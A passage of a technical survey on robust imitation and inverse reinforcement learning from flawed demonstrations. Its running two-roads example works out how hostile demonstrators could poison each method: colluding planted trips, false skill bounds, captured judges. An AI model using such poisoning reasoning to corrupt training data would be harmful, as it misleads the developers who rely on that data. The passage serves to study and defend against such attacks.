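D-REX (2020) does not need a human to rank trajectories. It trains a policy by behavior cloning, runs it with increasing amounts of random noise added to its actions, ranks the trajectories with less noise as better, and passes the ranking to T-REX. This works if noise makes the policy worse, which is plausible for a policy that can already do the task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) object in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* that this assumption can fail when the data include random or malicious demonstrations.

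For the two roads, it holds in clear weather but fails in fog. The table shows the share of trips that take North, the better road.

| Policy | D-REX's rank | Clear weather | Fog | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Best | 89% | 35% | 88% |
| Half cloned, half random | Middle | 70% | 42.5% | 69% |
| Random | Worst | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In fog, D-REX ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order, and a reward function that fits this order favors South. An engineer who checked the assumption on all trips together would miss this, because noise lowers the overall share of good choices from 88% to 50%.

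With only two roads, noise always moves the share of trajectories on each road toward half. D-REX therefore favors whichever road the cloned policy already takes more often, and its ranking adds no information about which road is better. The ranking can help a learner that has to work out what good trajectories have in common, but it can't correct for a planted majority of demonstrations.

### Adjusting weights to fit a ranking

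Zhang and colleagues combine weights with rankings in a method called Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning (CAIL). Every state and action in the data gets a weight, and a small part of the trajectories comes with a ranking. Two loss functions divide the work. The inner loss measures how well the learner imitates the weighted data. The outer loss measures how far the learner's reward function disagrees with the known ranking. Each round of training has three steps:

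1. Make a trial update of the learner on the inner loss, using the current weights.
2. Work out how a small change in each weight would have altered the outer loss after this trial update, and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

An example's weight falls if imitating it makes the reward function agree less with the ranking. Zhang and colleagues use AIRL for the inner loop, a method related to GAIL whose discriminator also yields a reward function.

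They prove that the outer loss never rises, but the proof assumes that the learner skips any update for which the inner and outer losses do not pull it in similar directions. They also prove that the weights approach a point where small changes no longer help. This point is the best one only if the outer loss is convex in the weights, and even then it is best only at reproducing the ranking.

The experiments covered four tasks. In Reacher, a simulated two-link arm touches a target, and in Ant, a four-legged robot runs. The other two were versions of a bottle-moving task with an obstacle, one on a simulated arm and one on a real arm. For Reacher and Ant, a fifth of the data came from a fully trained policy and the rest from four partly trained ones, some of which performed worse than random. The researchers scripted the arm demonstrations, which ranged from nearly optimal paths to collisions.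 They ranked 5% of the trajectories, or ten out of 200. The table shows average returns; higher is better.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 |
| AIRL, unweighted | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| T-REX | −66.4 | −1,868 | −1,934 | −2,004 |
| D-REX | −78.1 | −2,468 | −1,817 | −1,538 |
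| Best known policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL performed best on every task, although its lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant (p = 0.14) or the simulated arm (p = 0.10). The comparison also put 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage, because they received evenly spaced scores derived from the ranking instead of real confidence scores. Having only ten ranked trajectories lowered T-REX's performance. With all 200 ranked, its return on Reacher rose to −27, though it varied a lot between runs. CAIL did about as well with two ranked trajectories (−8.0) as with 200 (−7.8).

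Zhang and colleagues write that the data may include malicious policies and that their weights can avoid the harm these policies do. They call a demonstration malicious if it fails at the task, for example by ending in a collision. Nobody in the experiments chose demonstrations to teach the learner something false. The claim also depends on the ranking, which the researchers made from the true rewards.

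An accurate ranking of single trips would help with the hostile drivers, because CAIL weights individual actions and so could keep a hostile driver's 54 good trips and discount the 6 bad ones. But the ranking has to include foggy trips. If the ranker sorts a random 5% of the 6,000 trips, the chance of getting at least one foggy trip on each road is about 80%, and at 1% it falls to about 14%. A tiny ranking was enough on Reacher, probably because the worse policies there were worse in general, whereas the hostile drivers are worse only in fog.

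Even if the ranking includes a correct foggy pair, the correction may be small, because the outer loss drops to zero almost as soon as the order is right. In the two-road example, the weights would stop changing once North was barely ahead. That is enough for a learner that maximizes its inferred reward, but one that imitates the weighted data would take North only slightly more than half the time.

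### Testing what the data teach

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, filter demonstrations using the trained robot's own successes and failures. Their method, Demo-SCORE, first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and runs it at several stages of training. A person or sensor records whether each trial succeeded. The method then trains small classifiers to predict success from the states the robot passed through, and picks the one that does best on trials from the last stage. It applies this classifier to the original demonstrations, drops those whose average predicted success is below a threshold, and trains a new policy on the rest.

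All the demonstrations in the study were successful, so Demo-SCORE measures how reliably a robot can copy a demonstration rather than how skilled the demonstrator was. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot that copies this grip tends to drop it. Chen and colleagues found that such differences can be hard for people to spot. In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, filtering raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4%. A rival method, which kept all the demonstrations and added the robot's own successful trials, reached 88.2%. On four tasks with real robot arms, filtering raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points over unfiltered training.

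This is a more independent source of judgment than D-REX's noise, because the hostile drivers can't affect how long a trip by South takes. If success means arriving quickly, the cloned car's foggy trips will tend to fail by South and succeed by North. The classifier can then filter out the planted trips, even though they outnumber the honest ones.

However, the test has to include fog. The study's main simulations used 400 trials, and only about seven of them would be foggy if fog were as rare as in the drivers' data. The engineers would have to test in fog deliberately, and they can do so only if they suspect that fog matters. The definition of success matters too, because if it only means arriving, a policy passes whichever road it takes. A saboteur who knows the test can plant behavior that does harm the test doesn't measure. Testing also requires somebody to run an untrusted policy before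 finding out what is wrong with it, which people who score recordings don't have to do.

Chen and colleagues also note that the first policy must succeed at least sometimes and reproduce the various strategies in the data, or its trials won't reveal which strategies are bad. Filtering means the robot learns from fewer situations, so they recommend it only for the final stage of training.

### Judging demonstrations by one another

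Some methods use no outside judgment. BCND, a 2021 variant of behavior cloning, weights each demonstrated action by the probability its previous policy gave that action. On the simulated Ant, Wang and colleagues found that BCND clearly beat plain cloning when half the demonstrations were optimal but did worse when fewer than a quarter were. It can do worse because it removes rare behavior, which in the foggy trips includes the honest choice, North. The first cloned policy takes North 35% of the time in fog, and successive rounds of weighting reduce that share to 22%, 14% and 8%.

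Wang and colleagues' own method, UID, assumes that bad demonstrations resemble a beginner's behavior. Early in training, it subtracts the learner's own behavior from the data and imitates what is left. This suits demonstrators who are still learning, and UID improved on GAIL as the share of optimal demonstrations fell. But a saboteur may not behave like a beginner. In fog, an untrained learner takes each road half the time. With a subtraction weight of 0.7, which worked best in their tests, UID subtracts 35 percentage points from each road's share, leaving nothing for North and 30 points for South.

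Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, aim to recover what the demonstrators meant to do. They assume that each demonstrated action is an intended action plus an error. Around every demonstrated action, their method, Counter-BC, draws a set of alternatives within a distance Δ, any of which the person might have intended. Training then minimizes, over all the examples,

entropy(π̂) + KL(π̂, π),

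where π is the learner's policy and π̂ is the same policy restricted to the set of alternatives. The first term is small when the policy commits itself to one action within the set, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small when the policy gives little probability to actions outside it. Because neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, a wider set lets the learner replace scattered actions with a smoother rule. At Δ = 0, the method is ordinary behavior cloning.

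The experiments used data from 20 volunteers, who steered a simulated car through an intersection, balanced a pole on a cart, drove around a racetrack and played air hockey with a robot arm. Counter-BC generally learned better policies than plain cloning, BCND and a method that estimates how expert the demonstrators are in each situation. The designer must choose Δ. If Δ is much too large, the policy can smooth away details the demonstrators intended and end up worse than a plain clone.

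The judgment of quality here rests on the assumption that all the demonstrators are trying to teach the same task, not on a person or a test. Sagheb and Losey state this assumption as a condition for using the method. Their artificial errors also had no preferred direction. If hostile drivers all steered slightly to the left at a bend that few other drivers used, Counter-BC would find a simple, consistent rule in their behavior and keep it.

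Counter-BC is poorly suited to choosing between roads because it needs actions such as steering angles, for which nearby numbers mean similar movements. If Δ is too small to connect North and South, Counter-BC copies the planted majority, as behavior cloning does. If Δ is large enough to cover both, any policy that always picks the same road in a given kind of weather minimizes the loss, regardless of the data.

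### Critiques in words

A learner given only a score may know that an action was bad but not what would have been better. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, replace scores with short written critiques. For each task, they built a program that measures features such as the distance between a robot's gripper and an object. The program uses these measurements to write a critique that describes how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good and how the robot should move instead.

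A small language model then learns to predict the critique from the state and action. The policy trains on a separate set of expert demonstrations, and training penalizes it whenever the language model assigns the expert's critique a lower probability given the policy's action than given the expert's action. The mixed-quality data affect the policy only through the language model, which learned from them how critiques of good and bad actions differ.

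Critiques raised the success rate of behavior cloning from 34.4% to 47.2% on a task in which a robot arm pushes two blocks into target zones, and from 54.8% to 80.4% on a task in which it puts a lid on a box. A version that expressed the same three judgments as fixed categories instead of in language reached 82.0% on the box task but only 40.4% on the block task, so it is less clear how much of the gain depends on language.

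The accuracy of the critiques made a large difference. When the researchers shuffled the critiques at random among the examples, success on the box task fell to 55.6%, about the level of cloning without critiques. They also tried critiques from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones. It agreed with the program's advice on movement only 18.8% of the time, and success was 55.2%. Using a larger captioning model raised success to 61.6%, still well below the rate with the program's critiques.

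This method requires trusting the engineers who wrote the critique program and, in the main experiments, whoever chose the expert demonstrations. Shuffling the critiques did little harm compared with plain cloning, partly because the policy was still copying real experts. Yang and colleagues also tested the method without a trusted expert set, using stretches of data in which the program had approved several actions in a row. The program then determined both what the policy copied and how the critiques corrected it. In the example of the two roads, someone would have to write a rule about driving in fog. An engineer who already knows that North is better could write one easily, but would have little need to learn this from the drivers.

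### What an attacker would have to corrupt

Trusting another source instead of the demonstrators helps when that source provides evidence they did not supply. A passenger who has taken both roads in fog or a stopwatch in a test car can provide such evidence. D-REX, BCND and UID add none because they compute their rankings or weights from the same trips that the hostile drivers planted.

An independent source can also be much smaller than the dataset. Suppose five judges each say which road is better in fog, and each is right 88% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority verdict is right about 99% of the time, and planted trips can't change it. However, the hostile drivers needed 31 planted trips to put South ahead, and now they need to control only three judges. A company that can choose and check its five judges is still better off, because it could hardly vet a hundred drivers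 as thoroughly. But if the judges are anonymous users rating routes in an app, the hostile drivers can sign up as judges too.

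## Estimating or bounding each demonstrator's skill

Without trustworthy judges, a learner can still try to estimate each driver's skill from the trip records alone, if they identify who drove each trip, and give better drivers more weight. It can also use a declared limit on how far each driver falls short of the best possible driving, and keep only the reward functions consistent with every limit. However, estimated skill mostly measures how well a driver agrees with the others, and a declared limit is only as reliable as whoever declares it.

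### Part expert, part coin toss

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe every demonstrator as a mixture of an expert and a coin toss. Their method, ILEED, learns a single policy π, which it treats as optimal, and a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 for each demonstrator. The probability that demonstrator i takes an action is

P(action) = ρᵢ × π(action) + (1 − ρᵢ) / (number of actions).

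A demonstrator with ρ = 1 follows π, and one with ρ = 0 chooses actions at random. The formula cannot represent a demonstrator who is worse than random. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, lower skill instead means a wider spread around the optimal action.

Skill can also vary with the situation. In ILEED, a neural network turns each state into a short list of numbers representing the abilities that state calls for, without being given a definition of those abilities. Each demonstrator has a matching list of how strong they are in each ability. ILEED takes the dot product of the two lists and converts it into a number between 0 and 1, which is the demonstrator's estimated skill in that state.

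Training adjusts π and all the skill levels together to maximize the joint log-likelihood, which is the sum of ln P(action) over every recorded action of every demonstrator. If the demonstrators behave as the formula assumes, the true policy is one of the solutions, but there may be others. For example, if a driver takes North 88% of the time, an optimal policy of always taking North with ρ = 0.76 fits her actions as well as an optimal policy of taking North 88% of the time with ρ = 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the solution is unique under further conditions, which include knowing the correct ability list for each state.

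In one experiment, ten simulated demonstrators played a grid game with obstacles. One followed a trained policy 99% of the time, and the other nine did so 1% of the time. ILEED's policy scored 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.18 for behavior cloning. The gains were smaller with human demonstrators. Six operators used a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Averaged across seven selections of their recordings, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time and a version of behavior cloning with memory succeeded 61.6% of the time. On the full set of recordings, both succeeded 78% of the time.

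ILEED's skill estimates also looked sensible. Beliaev and colleagues divided online chess players into five groups by rating and trained ILEED on their endgames without revealing the ratings. Estimated skill rose steadily from the lowest-rated group (0.9207) to the highest (0.9329).

ILEED let skill vary with the situation in only one experiment, because doing so had not helped in the others. In that experiment, three demonstrators had each mastered one of three consecutive tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, while the best of the three scored 0.44. When all three were competent at every task, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94.

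### Agreement in place of skill

ILEED could discount nine incompetent demonstrators out of ten because they acted at random. Only the competent demonstrator's behavior had a pattern that the policy π could fit, so the likelihood was highest when π matched it. If the other nine had shared a bad habit, the same calculation would have favored a policy with that habit.

The approach comes from crowdsourcing, where researchers have long estimated annotators' error rates from their answers alone. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) found that models that do this were robust to spam workers, who answer at random. The hostile drivers resemble the paper's "colluding workers", who all give the same answer to steer the majority.

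The hostile drivers take the better road slightly more often overall than the honest ones, so a single score per driver favors them even if the learner is given the better road. ILEED isn't given it and compares each driver with the policy it is fitting at the same time, which favors the hostile drivers further. They always take North in clear weather, whereas honest drivers mistakenly fail to on about one clear trip in eight. The most likely fit gives the hostile drivers a skill of 1 and the honest drivers about 0.76, so the hostile drivers' planted trips in fog get more weight.

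| What the learner fits | Hostile drivers' skill in fog | Honest drivers' skill in fog | South in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy (behavior cloning) | Same for all | Same for all | 65% |
| One policy, one skill level per driver | 1 | About 0.76 | About 75% |
| One policy, separate skill levels for clear weather and fog | 1 | 0 for the 35 who took North | 100% |

The last row assumes that the 40 honest trips in fog came from 40 different drivers. ILEED can either take South to be right in fog and treat the 35 trips by North as coin tosses, or take North to be right and treat the 65 trips by South as coin tosses. The second explanation is far less likely. Separate skill levels stop the hostile drivers from earning credit in clear weather, but they also stop the honest drivers from using their good records there, and the honest drivers are outnumbered in fog.

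*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes a way to identify hostile annotators from their answers. It assumes that honest annotators do better than random and that their number exceeds the square of the number of possible answers. With two roads to choose from, five honest drivers would be enough. There are 90 honest drivers, but a learner can hardly estimate how any of them drives in fog from a single trip.

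*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents LEOS-IL, a method that assumes all demonstrators mix the same optimal and suboptimal behavior in different proportions. It trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator each action came from and uses the guesses to sort the actions into two groups. The data, including any agreement between demonstrators, do not show which group is optimal, so the method may estimate that a demonstrator who is right 90% of the time is right only 10% of the time. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to check a few actions, and they swap the groups' labels if most of the checked actions are labeled wrongly. They used five checks in the main experiments, but a single check worked about as well.

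One experiment on the simulated robot Ant used six demonstrators whose share of optimal actions ranged from 10% to 90%. LEOS-IL reached an average return of 6,085, while ILEED reached 1,428, only slightly more than behavior cloning's 1,342. The bad actions came from a partly trained policy rather than random choices, so they did not fit ILEED's formula. LEOS-IL also had the advantage of training through interaction with the environment, which ILEED does not do.

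Having an expert check one trip would not be enough for the two roads. North in clear weather and South in fog are both more typical of the hostile drivers than of the honest ones, so LEOS-IL would tend to group them together. An expert who checked a clear-weather trip would approve that group, including South in fog. If the expert instead checked a foggy trip and swapped the labels, the learner would get fog right and clear weather wrong.

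*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) also relies on a small number of the learner's own judgments. It doesn't assume that most workers are reliable, and it allows the unreliable ones to collude. The number of judgments needed depends on the share of reliable workers and the desired accuracy, but not on how many workers there are.

### A personal reward for each demonstrator

ILEED treats all bad driving as noise. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, add the possibility that a demonstrator is pursuing a slightly different goal. Their method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i a personal bias and an inverse temperature βᵢ. For a single choice, the model is

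P(action) ∝ exp(βᵢ × (shared reward + biasᵢ)).

IRLEED fits the shared reward, the biases and the inverse temperatures βᵢ together, again by maximizing the joint likelihood. As in maximum entropy IRL, training narrows the gap between demonstrated and predicted feature totals. It adjusts each bias to reduce that demonstrator's gap, and adjusts the shared reward to reduce the sum of all the gaps, each weighted by βᵢ. Demonstrators who seem more precise therefore have more influence on the shared reward.

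The likelihood alone can't separate a shared goal from personal ones, because it would be just as high if the shared reward were zero and the biases explained all of the demonstrators' behavior. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases, but they give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward.

In a grid world with 121 combinations of bias and noise, IRLEED's policies scored on average 30.3% higher than those of maximum entropy IRL. On two Atari games, it learned from a trained program's play and from recordings of people playing on screens with different colors and frame rates. It scored 17% higher there than the IRL method it builds on and 41% higher than ILEED. The grid-world biases were random and centered on zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators, unlike the hostile drivers' biases, which all point the same way.

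IRLEED could still do better than ILEED in fog, depending on the penalty. Suppose β is 2 for every driver, and each driver's penalty is λ/2 times the square of her bias toward one road. If λ is below about 3, IRLEED can attribute most of a hostile driver's six trips to her personal taste, so they count for little more than one trip. The shared reward then favors North, because 35 drivers took North and only 15 took South. With a larger λ, the number of trips matters more and the reward favors South. The attackers could respond by recruiting more drivers to make one foggy trip each. With 31 of them, the reward would favor South at any λ.

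### All the rewards that fit

A learner can also avoid committing to a single account of the demonstrators' mistakes by working with the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrations and the stated assumptions. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) credit this idea to Metelli and colleagues (2021), and show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that imperfect demonstrators can make the set smaller. Suppose an optimal expert takes one action, and a second demonstrator, known to perform at most ξ worse, takes another. The expert's action must then be better, but by no more than ξ.

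Poiani and colleagues need one demonstrator who is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove this requirement. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ, the most that its average reward can fall short of the best possible. A reward function r is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its bound. To check this, the learner looks for a number v(s) for each state that satisfies

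v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′), for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ) × (average of v over starting states) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k.

Here γ is the discount factor, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and dₖ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, so r · dₖ is its average reward. The first line makes v at least as large as the total reward the best policy could earn from each state. The second requires the demonstrator to come within εₖ of that reward. Since dₖ comes from the data, both lines are linear in the unknowns r and v, and standard linear programming software can solve them.

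Consider an honest driver who takes North on 88% of her foggy trips and declares ε = 0.12. If North is better by g, she loses 0.12 × g per trip on average, so g can be at most 1. If South is better by h, she loses 0.88 × h, so h can be at most 0.136. Her feasible set therefore runs from −0.136 to 1, where positive numbers mean that North is better. (Kim and colleagues scale rewards so that they are never negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. The numbers for the drivers leave this step out.)

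The set usually contains many rewards, and Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the average demonstrator outperforms a poor baseline policy by the most. If all the drivers are honest and the baseline picks roads at random, this rule selects the correct advantage of 1.

### What the bounds guarantee

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks if some reward still in the set implies a loss for the new behavior that is larger than the new bound, ε. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition, ε < α/n, that is sufficient but not necessary. Here α is the share of the new demonstrator's behavior that falls on state–action pairs no earlier demonstrator visited, and n is the number of pairs already visited. With 100 pairs visited and half of the new behavior outside them, the bound would have to be below 0.005 to meet this condition.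 The threshold is so low because the rewards must sum to 1.

A demonstrator therefore has the most influence when it behaves unlike the others and declares a small bound. This is reasonable for a skilled driver who knows a road the others have never tried, but it also gives a lot of influence to a demonstrator that lies about its bound.

Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest loss that truly optimal behavior would have under any reward remaining in the set. If this loss is zero, that behavior is optimal under every remaining reward. They prove two upper bounds on this loss.

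The limit is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behavior. If d is the occupancy measure of the mixture, d* the optimal one and ε the same mixture of the bounds, the loss is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where the first term adds up the absolute differences between d and d*. For the honest driver in fog, this gives 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36. The actual figure is 0.136, because that is what a driver who always takes North would lose if South were better by as much as the set allows.

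The other guarantee works even if no demonstrator is near-optimal, as when each driver knows a different shortcut. It requires the demonstrators to rule out every reward whose optimal behavior would lose more than a chosen amount, δ. To rule out such a reward, the learner needs a demonstrator whose loss under some correct reward is within δ of its bound. The advantage of optimal behavior over that demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The demonstrator's loss then exceeds its bound, so the learner can exclude the wrong reward. Bounds that are much too generous exclude few rewards.

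### Sets, likelihoods and rankings

Kim and colleagues prove that two common kinds of estimator can remain badly wrong on data for which the first guarantee is arbitrarily strong. In their example for maximum entropy IRL, one demonstrator almost always takes the right action and many bad ones always take the wrong action. The bad demonstrators truthfully declare ε = 1, which excludes nothing, so they don't affect the feasible set. But a likelihood estimator is fitted to their actions too, and with enough bad demonstrators it rates the wrong action higher. Two are enough to make the wrong action look better by at least 0.5 if β = 1 for everyone, and 13 are enough if β = 0.1 for the bad ones.

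The ranking example has three actions and four demonstrators. The good demonstrator always takes the best action, two mediocre ones usually take the second, and a bad one takes the third. The comparisons correctly rank the other three demonstrators above the bad one, but none is between the good demonstrator and a mediocre one. The formula that T-REX and D-REX use then gives all the reward to the second action, because two of the three comparisons favor it. Adding a single comparison between the good demonstrator and a mediocre one would put the best action ahead, so this example is less worrying than the other.

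In the proof, the researcher sets the maximum entropy estimator's β values in advance. ILEED and IRLEED learn how reliable each demonstrator is, so the proof doesn't show that they would fail on the same data.

The experiments compared the feasible-set method with maximum entropy IRL. In a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew only one portal. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the loss from acting optimally under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with feasible sets, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum entropy IRL. When each added demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the final loss was 0.002 with feasible sets and 0.330 with maximum entropy IRL.

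Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required chained calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" as a placeholder for the other four. After training, the model had to score a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 70.2% of the time on average with feasible sets and 32.3% with maximum entropy IRL, which is worse than guessing. The feasible-set method had some advantage, because its baseline solutions consisted entirely of "unknown" calls and so gave the learner examples of mistakes.

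Every demonstrator in both experiments had the same bound, 0.1, and none of them tried to mislead the learner.

### A false bound

Kim and colleagues assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the true reward. A hostile driver can violate this assumption by declaring one false bound. Suppose she always takes South in fog and declares ε = 0.1. If North is better by g, she loses g on every trip, so her bound requires g ≤ 0.1. Together with the honest driver's bound, this restricts g to between −0.136 and 0.1, which excludes the true value of 1.

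Adding honest drivers can't restore the true reward once it has been excluded, because they can only add constraints. A single hostile driver is enough to exclude it here, whereas the attackers needed 31 planted trips to put South ahead against a likelihood estimator. To make the learner choose South, however, there must still be enough hostile drivers relative to honest ones. With one of each, the average demonstrator takes North 44% of the time, less than the random baseline, so the rule for choosing a reward selects −0.136, which favors South. With two honest drivers and one hostile driver, the average is 59%, and the rule selects 0.1, which still favors North. A hostile driver who declares ε = 0 excludes every reward that favors North, so the rule can at best treat the roads as equal.

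The measure behind the two guarantees doesn't reflect any of this. Always taking North still loses at most 0.136 under the remaining rewards, as it did before the lie. But a learner that adopts the reward of −0.136 will always take South, which loses 1 on every foggy trip under the true reward.

An honest driver can have the same effect by accident. If the learner has seen her in fog only once, and she missed the turn that day, her record looks like that of someone who always takes South. Her bound of 0.12 then excludes the true reward, even though it is true of her driving in general.

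If the learner asked for one bound on each driver's whole record, the hostile drivers would not have to lie. A hostile driver loses 1 on a tenth of her trips, so she can truthfully declare ε = 0.10, which is lower than the honest drivers' 0.12. The true reward stays in the set, but so do rewards that favor South in fog, because honest drivers make less than 1% of their trips in fog and would lose very little under those rewards. The choice then depends on the comparison with the baseline. Since most foggy trips go by South, this comparison favors South in fog, by about 0.2 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

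### When contradictions reveal a lie

When bounds are the only constraints, a false bound can't contradict the honest ones, because a constant reward satisfies them all. Under a constant reward, all actions are equally good, so no demonstrator loses anything. The hostile driver's declaration therefore narrows the set of feasible rewards without emptying it.

The set of rewards that fit can become empty if the learner also knows that some demonstrators are better than others. Kim and colleagues allow such comparisons as additional constraints. Suppose a trusted test shows that the honest driver outperforms the hostile one in fog by at least 0.5 per trip. Since they differ on 88% of trips, North must be better by at least 0.5/0.88, or 0.57. This contradicts the hostile driver's limit of 0.1, so no reward fits. The learner then knows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. It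 could be an honest driver's underestimate of her own mistakes.

A hostile driver who expects the test can avoid the contradiction by declaring ε = 0.6. The feasible advantages then run from 0.57 to 0.6. This range still excludes the true advantage, but every remaining reward favors North, so the comparison prevents the reversal without exposing her.

Contradictions are harder to spot in the neural network version, which replaces the constraints with penalties. A false bound leaves a penalty that training cannot remove, but ordinary fitting errors can look the same. Kim and colleagues also suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose values and tightening them while watching the penalties. An engineer who stops tightening when the penalties rise may never notice that two demonstrators contradict each other.

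The comparisons must also be more trustworthy than the bounds. If the hostile drivers could plant a false comparison in which the always-South driver beats the honest one by 0.1 per trip, South would have to be better by at least 0.114. The honest driver's bound allows up to 0.136, so some rewards would remain in the set, and all of them would favor South.

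## Discarding outliers when most demonstrators are honest

If most demonstrators are honest, a learner with no trusted judges and no reliable bounds on skill may still be able to discard or outvote demonstrations that disagree with the rest. In *Good in Bad (GiB)*, Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume an honest majority, with good demonstrations outnumbering suboptimal ones. They add that a learner without quality labels picks up the dominant pattern, so it will probably learn bad behavior if most demonstrations are bad.

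### Discarding what adds disorder

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, 2021) defines a demonstration as adversarial if it departs from the optimal policy, or policies, of the task's expert. This definition doesn't depend on intent, so it can include a demonstration by a confused beginner but excludes one by a hostile driver who takes North in clear weather. Taken literally, it also covers the record of nearly every honest driver, since someone who takes the better road 88% of the time will almost certainly take the worse one at least once in 60 trips.

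Their method gives each demonstration d a weight w(d) between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the designer is prepared to trust. The method then solves

min over w, max over π: Σ w(d) × p(s, d) × H(π, s), summed over demonstrations d and states s.

Here p(s, d) is how often demonstration d visits state s, and H(π, s) is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in s, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if it chooses uniformly at random. As in maximum entropy IRL, the policy must match the feature totals of the weighted demonstrations. For given weights, the inner step finds the highest-entropy policy that does so. The outer step moves weight toward demonstrations that make this policy more predictable. Matching demonstrations that contradict one another requires a more random policy, so the method tends to drop those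 that contradict the rest.

In a small grid world, the method gave no weight to one adversarial path when two correct ones were available. It also rejected random paths when they outnumbered correct ones three to two, because random moves raise entropy. Hussein and colleagues also tested the method on two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a two-link arm. They made adversarial demonstrations by replacing the expert's actions with the opposite ones. With four correct demonstrations and two adversarial ones, the method removed the adversarial ones and kept its performance. When adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, the method and those it was compared with all produced policies that were close to random.

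The group also tried the method on tea-making. Three people made tea 12 times each, adding the ingredients in any order, and the researchers added demonstrations in which an ingredient was missing. The method's accuracy held steady until the incorrect demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, while the accuracy of ordinary behavior cloning fell as more incorrect ones were added. A robot then made tea with the learned policy. In a follow-up, *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum detected incorrect videos of tea-making and salad-making even when these made up 40% of the set.

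The same calculation fails in the two-roads example. Suppose each driver's 60 trips count as one demonstration and the designer correctly sets M to 90. The average entropy per trip is about 0.366 if the method drops the 10 hostile drivers, but about 0.346 if it drops 10 typical honest drivers instead. The hostile drivers add disorder in fog, but they never slip in clear weather, where 98% of the trips take place. The method therefore keeps them and discards honest drivers with less consistent records.

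### Taking the median of small batches

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, give a stronger guarantee. They let an adversary replace any fraction δ < 1/2 of the recorded state–action pairs with arbitrary ones. Ordinary behavior cloning minimizes the average loss over the data, which a few extreme examples can shift substantially. Liu and colleagues instead use a median of means. They split the data at random into batches, average the loss within each batch, and use the batch with the median average.

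The batch size must be at most 1/(3δ). With N examples there are then at least 3δN batches, and the δN corrupted examples can contaminate at most a third of them, so the median has clean batches on both sides. Since a batch must contain at least one example, this condition requires δ to be at most one third, although the definition allows any δ below one half.

The full method compares policies in pairs. It looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest rival π′, where the score is the median over batches of loss(π) − loss(π′). The guarantee concerns the distance between the learned policy and the expert's, squared and averaged over the states the expert visits. This is at most a constant times

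log(number of candidate policies) / N + τ,

where τ is the final value of the objective. More data shrinks the first term. The second includes a part proportional to δ, which remains however much data the learner collects.

On four simulated robots, the method performed nearly as well with up to 20% corrupted data as ordinary cloning did with clean data. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data. The researchers picked the corrupted examples at random and set their actions either to the extremes of the allowed range or to random values, so the experiments did not test the method against an adversary who plans, although the theorem covers that case.

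The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy is accurate in a rare situation. Fog accounts for only 0.7% of the honest drivers' trips, so a policy that always took South in fog would add less than 0.006 to the average squared distance. With δ = 10%, a batch can contain three trips, and about 95% of these batches include no foggy trip. Two policies that agree in clear weather therefore have a median difference of exactly zero, whatever they do in fog. Even if only the 60 misleading trips count as corrupted, which allows batches of 33, more than half of the batches still contain no foggy trip.

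### Separating a mixture

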